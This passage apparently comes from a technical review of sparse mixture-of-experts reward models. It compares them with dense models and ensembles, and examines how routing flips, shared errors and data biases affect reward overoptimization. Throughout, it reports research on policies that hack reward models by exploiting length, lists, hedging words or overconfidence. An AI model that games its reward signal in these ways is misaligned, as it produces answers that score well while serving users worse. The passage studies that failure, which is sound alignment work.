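| V-MoE (32 experts, $k = 2$) | 12.4 | 56.5% | 17.8% | 49.8% |

Much of V-MoE's advantage under attack may therefore come from its ordinary accuracy. That would still fit the capacity argument, which only requires a better model for the same computation. But V-MoE used 39% more computation than the dense model, even though the paper describes their computation as equal. A fairer comparison is with a larger dense model that roughly matched V-MoE's performance. That model needed 17.9 billion operations, and V-MoE used about 31% fewer.

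On JFT-300M, robustness improved as experts were added, up to 16, and the results for 16 and 32 were almost identical. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all the models with more than two experts did about equally well under attack. This counts against the capacity argument, because a reward model is also fine-tuned, usually on far less data than ImageNet provides. The hundreds of experts it inherits from pretraining may therefore add little robustness.

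### Keeping conflicting preferences apart

Another argument for experts is that people often want different things in different situations, such as a short answer in casual conversation and a detailed one in a tutorial. A model that blends these preferences may learn to reward length in general, which a policy can exploit. Separate experts could learn each preference in its own setting.

*DMoERM* directly tests this kind of interference in text reward models. A model trained only on roleplay agreed with human preferences on 56.7% of roleplay pairs. Adding casual chat and creative writing to its training data reduced this to 52.0%. Mixed training also lowered agreement on the other two tasks by about three percentage points each.

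The design that followed has two layers. A frozen router assigns each prompt to one of five task categories and runs only that category's reward model. Within that model, several experts score separate qualities (six for roleplay, including empathy and conversational sense), and a small network combines their internal outputs into one score. The full system agreed with human labels 6 to 8 percentage points more often than the alternatives. But it was also trained on extra labels from another language model, which had compared the answers on each quality, so the gain doesn't come from the architecture alone.

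The absence of overoptimization in *DMoERM* is weak support for sparse routing because the experiment did not use the sparse part of the design. It used only roleplay prompts and only the inner layer, where every expert scores every answer.

*PrefMoE* tests the argument on simulated robots, using a reward model with a soft blend of four experts on a shared network. With one expert, the model reduces to an existing one, PrefMMT, which makes a convenient baseline. The researchers trained the reward models on human comparisons, used them to label a fixed set of recorded movements, and trained policies on the labeled data.

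| Setting | One expert (PrefMMT) | Four experts (*PrefMoE*) |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, average score | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Maze navigation, average score | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Object manipulation, success rate | 73.4% | 74.6% |
| Locomotion score lost per extra 10% of labels flipped | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The maze average may be unreliable because the paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which model did better on one of the two mazes. The locomotion gap was negligible with labels from 10 annotators and wide with labels from 100, although the total number of comparisons was the same. The small gain in object manipulation fits this pattern, since those labels came from only 10 people.

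*PrefMoE* is good evidence that extra experts can help a reward model handle inconsistent labels. But four experts have more parameters than one, so specialization may not explain the whole gain. The policies also learned from a fixed collection of movements, so they had little chance to discover new behaviour that the reward model overrated.

Any router is also limited by what its input contains. Experts can separate preferences that vary with the prompt or the answer, but they cannot give two people different scores for the same text unless the input identifies them. If 60 of 100 unidentified people prefer answer A to answer B, the best Bradley–Terry score gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, however many experts the model has.

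### How far a mixture resembles an ensemble

An ensemble combines several reward models trained for the same job, which can protect against overoptimization. A sparse layer also combines several networks, so one might expect it to give the same protection. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the proxy and gold method to measure how well ensembles protect in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five dense reward models on identical data with different random seeds, then combined the scores using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

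Suppose an answer deserves a score of 0. Four models give it 0, and a faulty one gives it 5. Averaging the scores gives 1, so a policy can still gain by fooling the faulty model. Taking the minimum gives 0. Subtracting half the variance, which is 4, from the mean gives −1, so the policy loses by causing disagreement. A router that sent the whole answer to the faulty model would return 5.

The results fit this reasoning. When the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels, best-of-$n$ selection against the mean still overoptimized, but selection against the minimum or the variance-penalized score did not, up to 12,500 samples. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which significantly reduced performance. Ensembles improved results beyond the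 gains from larger reward models, so the two kinds of protection are at least partly separate.

The conservative methods work because every member of an ensemble scores the same answer, and disagreement between the scores is a warning. A sparse reward model lacks this comparison because the unselected experts in a sparse layer never run. Running them all would remove the saving in computation and apply experts to tokens they were rarely trained on. The experts also output internal vectors rather than scores, so there is no obvious minimum to take.

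Ensemble members can share most of their network without losing much of the ensemble's benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained a reward model with three scoring heads on one shared dense body. Policies trained against it reached gold rewards similar to those from three full reward models. But all three heads score every answer, unlike the experts in top-k routing.

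*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights of up to ten dense reward models into one. On a summarization task with an AI judge, a policy trained against an average of six models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single reward model. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the policy's peak performance.

The proposed explanation is that averaging suppresses features that only a few of the models learned. In a simplified model, if each training run learns a feature with probability $p$, the feature's strength after averaging is proportional to $p$ when predictions are averaged and to $p^2$ when weights are averaged. With weight averaging, a feature learned in 90% of runs therefore keeps 0.81 of its strength, while one learned in 20% of runs keeps 0.04. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share,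 such as scoring long summaries too highly.

This weakens the case for sparse routing, because weight averaging protects a reward model by removing what is peculiar to each member, while specialization relies on experts learning different things. If averaging is the safer choice, *WARM* supports merging the experts (as in *UMM-RM*) more than keeping them separate.

### From altered pixels to free text

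The image results are the best direct evidence that sparse models resist deliberate attacks, but a policy attacks a reward model differently. The image attacker begins with a real picture and may change it only slightly, so the correct label stays the same. It also uses the classifier's gradients to choose each change. A policy receives only scores, but it can produce any text, so an answer that exploits the reward model may have little in common with any answer in the preference data.

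A Lipschitz constant limits the effect of small changes. With $L = 1$, a change of 0.1 can add at most 0.1 to the score, but a different answer at a distance of 10 could add as much as 10. Dividing $L$ by $\sqrt{32}$ reduces that limit to about 1.8, which would still allow an 85% preference for the wrong answer on the Bradley–Terry scale. The theorem's protection might carry over to small edits, such as a changed synonym or an added heading, which are the closest match to the pixel experiments.

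The constant $L$ also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score halves $L$ without changing which answer ranks higher, and if the KL coefficient is halved too, the ideal policy is unchanged. For reward models, the useful measure is sensitivity divided by the gap in score between good and bad answers. The image experiments measured classification errors, which do not give this ratio.

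*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, with fixed edits, gradient-based search and policy training. Each method exposed different weaknesses. Under policy training, the reward models gave near-perfect scores while the policies' accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain in reward came from changes in style. A sparse reward model could therefore pass a text version of the pixel test and still fail against a trained policy.

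## The case that routing matters less than errors all experts share

Policies also exploit dense reward models, which have no router. They learn to write long or confident-sounding answers because the reward model overrates such answers. That bias can come from the preference data or from the pretrained language model that the reward model is built on. If it does, every expert in a sparse reward model inherits it, and the router's choice of experts matters little. This argument combines results on dense models, and nobody appears to have made it for sparse reward models in particular.

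Two published explanations of how such a bias arises do not depend on a router. According to the survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues, a reward model has to compress many human values into one number, and it keeps surface features that went along with human approval, such as formatting or an authoritative tone. A policy can produce these features more easily than it can produce better answers. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, attribute the bias to noisy, subjective annotations and the tendency of neural networks to learn shortcuts.

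### Which errors an ensemble removes

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested how much reward models share their errors. The researchers pretrained five copies of T5, a dense language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times, with new seeds, for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and summarizing news without factual errors. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

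On held-out Reddit data, the 25 largest models were almost equally accurate (71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8), but they often disagreed about which of 64 summaries was best. Two models with the same pretraining seed chose the same summary 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining seeds did so 26% of the time.

The best of 64 summaries scored 2.21 points higher than a random one on the reward model used to choose it. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by other models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. By this rough split, about 11% of the apparent gain was specific to one fine-tuning run and another 13% to one pretraining run. The remaining 76% mixes real improvement with errors that all the models shared.

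Eisenstein and colleagues next combined the models into ensembles of five, using either five fine-tuning seeds on one pretrained copy or five pretraining seeds. They tried taking the mean, median, minimum, and mean minus the standard deviation of the scores. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a minimum or median across models would be meaningless without some adjustment. They therefore added a small penalty that kept each pair's scores centred near zero. A larger T5 model served as the gold reward. The table gives results for the mean, which usually did as well as any other rule.

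| Reward signal | Reddit win rate, best of 64 | Helpfulness win rate, best of 32 | Change in Reddit gold reward with a weaker KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% | −1.39 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% | −0.92 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% | −0.45 |

The win rates compare policies optimized with the largest reward models against the policy before optimization. The last column comes from reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models and shows the effect of lowering the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01, which let the policy move further. Ensembles that varied the fine-tuning seed prevented about a third of the loss in gold reward, and those that varied the pretraining seed prevented about two thirds. With larger reward models, the gold reward no longer fell under the pretraining-seed ensembles. But the gold model was trained on the same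 preferences as the proxies, and evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on them, revealed more reward hacking.

Several habits persisted even with ensembles of reward models pretrained from different seeds. On the helpfulness task, the share of answers containing a list rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so counting them would not have predicted this. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. The preference data slightly favoured longer summaries, and training greatly amplified that preference. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is one way to avoid factual errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves so far from the training examples that all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

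Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a result that explains this pattern. Write the score from training run $i$ as

$$r_i(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + e_i(x,y),$$

where $r^*$ is the gold reward, $b$ is the error common to all runs, and $e_i$ averages to zero across runs. Suppose the rewards are bounded and each policy is the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. As the number of models $n$ grows, a policy that trains on their average approaches the gold reward of a policy that trains on $r^* + b$. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 5 models to 20 roughly halves it, but no number of models removes $b$.

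### Why experts resemble fine-tuning seeds

The experts in *UMM-RM* start as copies of one feed-forward network, learn from the same preference dataset, and share the attention layers and scoring head. Like reward models that differ only in fine-tuning seed, they start from one set of pretrained weights. They therefore lack the diversity that Eisenstein's better ensembles got from different pretraining runs.

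Experts could vary more than models fine-tuned with different seeds, because each of those models trains on the whole dataset, while the router gives each expert only some of the tokens. An error confined to one kind of text might therefore stay in a few experts. But a preference for length appears across most kinds of text, so every expert is likely to learn it.

The comparison is less exact for a reward model built from an already sparse checkpoint, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B. Its experts had all of pretraining to diverge, but they did so within one training run on one body of text rather than as independently pretrained models.

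Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one benchmark, when two general language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested general language models as judges of preference pairs and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove their shared blind spot. Experts inside one network probably share more of their errors than separate models do. Still, a correlation of 0.42 leaves room for errors that are not shared.

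### Biases from the data and from the base model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five dense reward models, four of them near the top of a standard leaderboard. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a model had judged correctly, the models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

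The oldest model had a length bias towards wordy answers, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length. This fits the view that data determine the main errors, and shows that those errors are not permanent.

The pretrained base model also contributes to shared errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about love and relationships lower. The underlying language models differed in the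 same way before any preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 pairs, and even then a similar gap persisted between Qwen and the other two bases. Fu and Xue trained their experts on at most 10,000 pairs from any one dataset, so the experts probably kept much of what they inherited from the base model. One-word answers are a narrow test, though, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is not necessarily an error that a policy can exploit.

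### Dense models also separate equally good answers

Route flips worry critics of sparse reward models because two equally good answers might get different scores. Dense reward models already have this fault. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, define two measures for it. Let $u$ be an answer's true quality, in whole-number levels, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest score gap that counts as a tie. Then

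$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big),$$
$$\mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

Discriminative ability, $D$, is the chance that a reward model scores a better answer clearly higher than a worse one. Specificity, $\mathrm{Spec}$, is the chance that it treats equally good answers as equal, and oversensitivity is $1 - \mathrm{Spec}$. A reward model can rank perfectly and still be oversensitive. Suppose each quality level is worth one point and each score has an independent error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A better answer then always outscores a worse one. But if scores more than $\epsilon = 0.1$ apart count as clearly different, specificity is $0.1 \times (2 - 0.1) = 0.19$, so 81% of equally good pairs get clearly different scores.

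One reward model scored answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and the doubles champion Robert Farah −19.3, although both answers are correct. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. Across four popular reward models, none with token-level routing, discriminative ability was 93% to 99% but specificity was only 35% to 45%. Averaging four runs with random dropout did not raise specificity for any of them, which suggests that most of these score differences are stable features of the model.

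The proposed remedy, reward clustering, uses dropout differently. The reward model scores each answer four times with a random 2% of its units switched off, and the spread of the scores gives an uncertainty $\sigma$. For two answers whose scores differ by $d$, the probability that the true difference is below a chosen limit $\Delta$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - d}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - d}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2},$$

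where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method groups answers so that every pair within a group exceeds a set probability, then replaces the scores with the groups' ranks. With $\Delta = 10$, a threshold of 0.8 and $s = 5$, two answers 4 points apart have a probability of 0.88 and can share a group. Two answers 8 points apart have a probability of 0.66 and cannot.

Clustering raised specificity by 5 to 37 percentage points and lowered discriminative ability by 2 to 14. In a controlled test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which 80% of pairs rewarded correctness and 20% rewarded hedging words. The policy first improved at its task, then got worse as it filled its answers with "possibly". Clustering largely prevented this decline.

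They also trained policies with the four popular reward models under two KL penalties and tested them on three benchmarks. Clustering improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation, and they count the other 14 as ties. Counting one of those results as a tie favors clustering. On a mathematics benchmark, the average for one reward model fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because a single run failed, and the drop counted as a tie only because that failure raised the standard deviation to 28.3. Some of the gains only reduced the losses from training. With another reward model, clustering raised the mathematics score from 39.5 to 45.9, but the policy had scored 47.2 before training.

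The specificity figures matter more to the dispute about routing than the remedy does. Unequal scores for equally good answers are evidence against a sparse reward model only if they are more common or larger than in a comparable dense one. These results show how many errors a reward model can have without routing, but they don't show that experts share their errors.

### What routing could add to the shared errors

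Shared errors set a minimum level of exploitability, and routing can add to it. In the equation above, part of a sparse reward model's own error $e$ comes from the choice of experts. Removing that part leaves the shared error $b$ in place, but this doesn't show that the routing part is small or that a policy won't exploit it.

When errors in the reward score add up, their effects on an answer's weight in the policy multiply. If all experts overrate lists by 0.5 points, the weight of an answer with a list grows 148-fold relative to an otherwise equal answer without one, at a KL coefficient of 0.1. If list markers also send tokens to an expert that adds another 0.2 points, the factor becomes $e^{7} \approx 1{,}097$. The routing error is less than half the size of the shared one, yet it increases the relative likelihood of the answer with a list by a further factor of about seven.

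Routing errors may also become more important as developers correct the errors all experts share. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against a dense reward model and added a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A policy that can no longer gain from length might likewise exploit an error in a particular expert, but this experiment did not test that because its reward model had no experts.

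The results from Eisenstein and colleagues also limit the claim that shared errors dominate. Averaging over pretraining seeds prevented two thirds of the loss in gold reward in the table's last column, so errors specific to one model can cause much of that loss. Dense models have such errors too, so the disagreement is about whether routing makes these errors larger or easier to find.

### Predictions for a sparse and a dense model

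Suppose developers train a dense and a sparse reward model on the same preferences, starting both from the same dense checkpoint and copying its layers into experts for the sparse one. If shared errors dominate, policies trained against the two models should reach similar peaks in gold reward and lose similar amounts afterwards. They should also pick up the same habits, such as longer answers or more lists. Most of the gain measured by the sparse model should also appear under the dense one, about as much as would appear under a second dense fine-tuning run, which was 89% in the Reddit experiment.

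If routing adds exploitable errors, a policy trained against the sparse model should gain noticeably less on the dense model's score. Its gold reward should fall sooner or further than that of a policy trained against the dense model, and it should develop some habits that raise only the sparse score. If the sparse model's extra capacity helps instead, gold reward should peak higher and decline more slowly with the sparse model.

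The two sides also disagree about the effect of better data. If shared errors dominate, removing a length bias from the preference data should help both reward models about equally. If routing adds its own errors, the sparse model should gain less, because the policy trained against it can still exploit those errors.

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is unlikely to settle whether routing matters less than shared errors. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves the policy to another bias, even when the true reward is known. If the gold judge was trained on the same preferences as the two reward models, it will miss many of the errors they share, and routing will appear to cause more of the damage than it does.

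## How much a change of expert can change the score

If routing adds errors of its own to a reward model, the most direct source is a route flip. The size of the jump that a flip causes inside one layer can be calculated, but how much of it reaches the end of a network has to be measured. Researchers have so far run these experiments on language models that write text and on image and video classifiers. None of the studies below measured a reward score.

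### The jump at a tie

Take the four-expert layer from the opening section, with $k = 2$, and raise expert C's router score until it equals B's. The router scores of A, B, C and D are now 2, 1, 1 and −1. Expert A has a gate weight of $e^2/(e^2+e) \approx 0.73$. The second place carries a weight of 0.27 whether B or C fills it, because their scores are equal. The layer's output is therefore one of

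$$y_B = 0.73\,E_A + 0.27\,E_B, \qquad y_C = 0.73\,E_A + 0.27\,E_C,$$

and the two differ by $0.27\,(E_C - E_B)$. With the outputs used earlier, 1.0 for B and −0.6 for C, the layer drops from 0.56 to 0.13. C's score has to pass B's by only the tiniest amount, so a layer with hard selection has no finite Lipschitz constant.

By the earlier formula, a flip at a tie changes the layer's output by the gate weight times the difference between the two experts' outputs. The last expert chosen has the smallest of $k$ weights that sum to one, so its weight is at most $1/k$. With $k = 1$, a flip replaces the layer's entire output. With $k = 8$, it changes the output by at most an eighth of the difference between the experts, and by less if the router strongly favours the top experts. Models that apply the softmax before selecting have a lower limit, $1/(k+1)$, because the expert left out has the same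 weight as the last one chosen. In the example, the tied weight falls to 0.21 and the jump shrinks to −0.33.

A larger $k$ may make flips smaller but more frequent. It moves the cutoff down the ranking, and if router scores have a bell-shaped distribution, the gaps between neighbouring scores narrow towards the middle.

A shared expert shrinks the jump if it takes weight away from the others. With the 75% share used in *UMM-RM*, the drop of 0.43 becomes 0.11. Some designs instead add the shared expert's output and leave the other weights unchanged. The jump then stays the same size and shrinks only relative to the layer's total output.

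The formula also shows what matters most, which is how much the two experts disagree about a token that either might process. Puigcerver and colleagues reach the same quantity by another route. Their router-stability lemma covers a smooth mixture, in which every expert runs and nothing drops out. With two experts, let $p$ be the first one's weight, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the vectors that the router multiplies by the input, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ the experts' own Lipschitz constants. The slope of the mixture then satisfies

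$$\|\nabla f\| \;\le\; p\,L_1 + (1-p)\,L_2 + p(1-p)\,|f_1 - f_2|\,\|s_1 - s_2\|.$$

The last term comes from the router. For a given difference between the experts, it is largest when the router weights them equally, at $p = 1/2$, where it equals a quarter of that difference times the length of $s_1 - s_2$. If the experts differ by 1.6 and $s_1 - s_2$ has length 2, the term is 0.8 at $p = 1/2$ but only 0.03 at $p = 0.99$. Multiplying both router vectors by 10 would raise the slope at the midpoint to 8 and make the transition a tenth as wide, but the total change across it would still be 1.6. Top-1 selection is the limit as the router vectors are scaled up further.

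### When the experts stay the same

The chosen experts cannot change if every router score moves by less than half the router margin. In the opening section's example the margin was 0.1, so the layer tolerates any shift below 0.05. To express this in terms of the token's vector, let $w_i$ be the router's vector for expert $i$. If the token's vector moves by $\Delta x$, no flip occurs as long as

$$s_i(x) - s_j(x) \;>\; \|w_i - w_j\|\,\|\Delta x\|$$

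for every chosen expert $i$ and every expert $j$ left out, where $s_i(x)$ is expert $i$'s router score. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sparse language model that appears in several of these studies, picks 8 of 128 experts, which gives 960 such pairs for each token in each layer.

Wang (2026), in *Admissible Perturbations in Piecewise-Smooth Computation*, proves a version for a whole network whose weights change slightly. A linear approximation predicts each gap in router score after the update. If every predicted gap, from the first layer to the last, exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}L\rho^2 + e$, the entire route stays the same. Here $\rho$ is the size of the update, $L$ limits how far a gap can curve away from its prediction, and $e$ covers rounding errors.

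In practice, some comparisons are far too close to pass. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Wang found two experts whose router scores differed by two units in the last stored binary digit. A tiny update to an earlier layer swapped them. The KL divergence between the original and updated models' next-token predictions rose from about $2\times10^{-12}$ to $3.24\times10^{-4}$, roughly the effect of moving a 50% probability to 51.3%. Forcing the same swap without the update reproduced the change, and undoing the swap removed it. The most likely next token was the same every time.

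In a second passage, one swap caused twelve further changes of expert, some of them two tokens later, and undoing the first swap undid them all. Wang was looking for updates that lowered the training loss within a strict limit on KL divergence, and traced these two swaps because the proposed updates behind them broke that limit, so they are not typical flips. They still show that a flip's effect can spread well beyond the layer where it happens.

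### How often experts change

Rounding alone changes which experts a model uses surprisingly often. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order varies between software. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a text-generation engine. They then passed the same text through the same model in Megatron, a training engine.

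The two engines disagreed on about 10% of router choices, counting one choice per token per layer. An average token had about six layers with a difference, out of 48, and 94% of tokens had at least one. (If flips struck every layer independently at a 10% rate, the figure would be above 99%, so some tokens must be more stable than others.)

The two engines' word probabilities also differed more for the sparse model than for a dense one, with a KL divergence of 0.0015 compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B. When Ma and colleagues made Megatron reuse SGLang's choices of expert, the sparse model's divergence fell to 0.00075. Flips therefore explain most of the gap between the two models, though the models also differ in size.

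*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies where ties between experts occur. A router with top-k selection divides the input space into cells, each with its own set of experts, and the output jumps at the boundaries between cells. At most points on a boundary, only two experts tie for the last of the k places. Within a ball of radius $R$, the share of space within $\epsilon$ of a tie among $n+1$ experts scales as $(\epsilon/R)^n$. If $\epsilon/R$ is 0.01, each extra expert in the tie reduces that share by a factor of about a hundred. The two-expert calculation above therefore covers nearly all the cases that matter.

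They also ask what happens to an input that drifts at random. Let $r$ be its distance from the nearest wall, scaled by the speed of the drift. The chance that it has crossed a wall by time $t$ is at least

$$2\big(1 - \Phi(r/\sqrt{t})\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $r = 1$ this gives 32% at $t = 1$, 62% at $t = 4$ and 92% at $t = 100$, and an input that drifts for long enough is certain to cross. A policy's answers do not drift at random, however, and Tran Huu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover adversarial or structured changes.

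### Softening the boundary

The same paper offers a way to remove the jump. The layer also uses an unchosen expert if its router score is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest chosen score. That expert's weight grows from zero when the gap is $\epsilon$ to full strength when the scores tie. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ in the four-expert example and the growth is linear. As C's router score rises from 0.8, the layer's output falls from 0.56 to 0.44 when C reaches 0.9, to 0.32 when C ties with B, and to 0.09 when C reaches 1.2 and B drops out. The output still changes steeply, but it does so continuously. The layer must run an extra expert whenever an unchosen score is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest chosen one. Training adjusts $\epsilon$ so that this adds half an expert per token on average.

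On a small language model with 16 experts, smoothing lowered perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 35.5 to 34.4 on clean text and from 44.2 to 42.9 on text altered by an attack. The attack raised perplexity by about a quarter with or without smoothing, so smoothing improved the model overall but did not make it more resistant to the attack. Tran Huu and colleagues also trained a version with smoothing that they then phased out, leaving ordinary top-2 routing. This version kept about three quarters of the gain on clean text. Since ordinary routing brings the jumps back, most of the benefit apparently came from better training rather than from removing the jumps.

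Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, also soften the cutoff only in training. They randomly vary the number of experts per token around 8, then use exactly 8 once the model is in use. In their best version, which uses between 6 and 10 experts, the expert ranked ninth for a token is trained on it about 35% of the time instead of never. This could reduce the jump, because the experts on either side of the cutoff would learn from the same tokens, but they did not measure how much those experts' outputs differ. They report that average benchmark scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 56.4 to 58.4. About three quarters of that gain came from one of the nine benchmarks, which rose by 14 points.

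Another approach leaves the cutoff alone and steadies the router scores. In an ordinary router, a token vector twice as long gives scores twice as large. This does not change the ranking, but scores of 2 and 1 become 4 and 2, and the gate weights move from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12. Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *L2R*, replace the usual score with

$$z_i = \phi(\|q\|)\,\psi(\|k_i\|)\cos\theta_i,$$

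where $q$ is a compressed version of the token's vector, $k_i$ is a learned vector for expert $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. The function $\phi$ stays between two fixed limits however long $q$ is, and $\psi$ reduces the influence of the length of $k_i$. This limits how far a change of scale can move the scores, and it improved results both for a language model and on ImageNet. But top-k selection still follows, so the output still jumps at a tie.

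### What flips cost a language model

Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, separates the effect of flips (changes in the chosen experts) from other damage. The experiment used OLMoE, a language model that picks 8 of 64 experts in each of 16 layers. Gu quantized the numbers that the attention layers keep from earlier tokens, storing each with less precision, in 4 bits. This harms the model's predictions directly, and it also shifts the routers' inputs, which changes the experts they pick. Gu used four runs on the same text to separate the two effects. The table shows the added loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The entry for quantization alone was calculated by subtraction.

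| Numbers stored | Experts from the undisturbed run | Experts from the quantized run |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 0 (baseline) | 0.0092 |
| In 4 bits | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

A loss increase of 0.0757 nats lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 7%. Restoring the original experts while keeping the 4-bit numbers removes 0.0175 nats, or 23% of the increase. The share due to routing averaged 31% over five repeated runs and was 43% in a final test on unused text. Changing experts also raised the loss about twice as much when the other numbers were disturbed as it did alone.

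The routing share is a net figure in which harmful and helpful flips largely cancel. In OLMoE, harmful flips added 0.043 nats and helpful ones removed 0.047. In a second model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the figures were 0.204 and 0.182. Router margin predicted moderately well whether a flip would occur (0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It could not predict whether the flip would do harm (0.49), and neither could a combination of router statistics from all 16 layers.

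A flip's direction may therefore depend on what the experts compute, which router scores do not show. Smoothing did little to repair the damage in OLMoE because it weakens helpful flips as much as harmful ones.

The 31% should be read with caution. The main experiment simulated quantization, and real 4-bit software did about a ninth as much damage, too little to tell whether the routing share was above zero. On a set of science questions, Gu found no clear drop in accuracy. Qwen1.5-MoE, which has a shared expert, had almost the same routing share (29%) as OLMoE. But its shared expert supplied only about a tenth of the layers' output, so it is a weak test of the protection a larger shared expert might give.

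Much larger changes in routing can severely damage a model's predictions. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) replaced every token's best-ranked experts with experts from the middle of the ranking. The loss of a small language model rose from 3.19 to 7.25 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by almost 60. Their training method, which gives more weight to experts with high losses, reduced the added loss by only 4.3%. It helped less in models that used twelve routed experts per token instead of six, which they attribute to each choice of expert mattering less. An ordinary flip swaps one expert for another ranked almost as high, so the experiment shows how different the experts are rather than the effect of a flip.

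Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, test more realistic alternative sets of experts. For each token in correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, they drew 32 other sets of 8 experts from the router's 32 highest-ranked. They tried each set in the last sparse layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the probability it gave to the actual next token. They then grouped the tokens by the average of these probabilities.

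| Average probability under alternative routes | Share of tokens | Router's own choice | Best of the 33 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

Almost any plausible route works for most tokens, but the choice matters a great deal for the least certain ones, where the gap was 20.4 percentage points. The router's choice on those tokens was the best of the 33 less than 1% of the time. The gap on such tokens was 12 to 25 points in three other sparse models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 11 points in the first sparse layer and 13 in a middle one, perhaps because later layers can correct an early error.

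These gaps exaggerate the effect of a typical flip. Yoon and colleagues use the correct token to pick the best of 33 routes, and an alternative route may change several experts at once. Picking the best of many routes would produce a gap even if the router chose at random. The contrast between certain and uncertain tokens is more convincing than the size of either gap.

### Deliberate flips in classifiers

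An attacker can look for the flips that do the most harm. The image experiments by Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that this is harder than the jump formula implies. Their usual attack changed up to about a fifth of the expert choices in the first sparse layer of V-MoE, and a stronger attack changed about half. V-MoE's accuracy still held up better than the dense model's in both cases. They suggest that experts probably give similar outputs for inputs near a routing boundary, which would make $E_C - E_B$ small where flips occur. They inferred this from the accuracy and did not compare the outputs directly.

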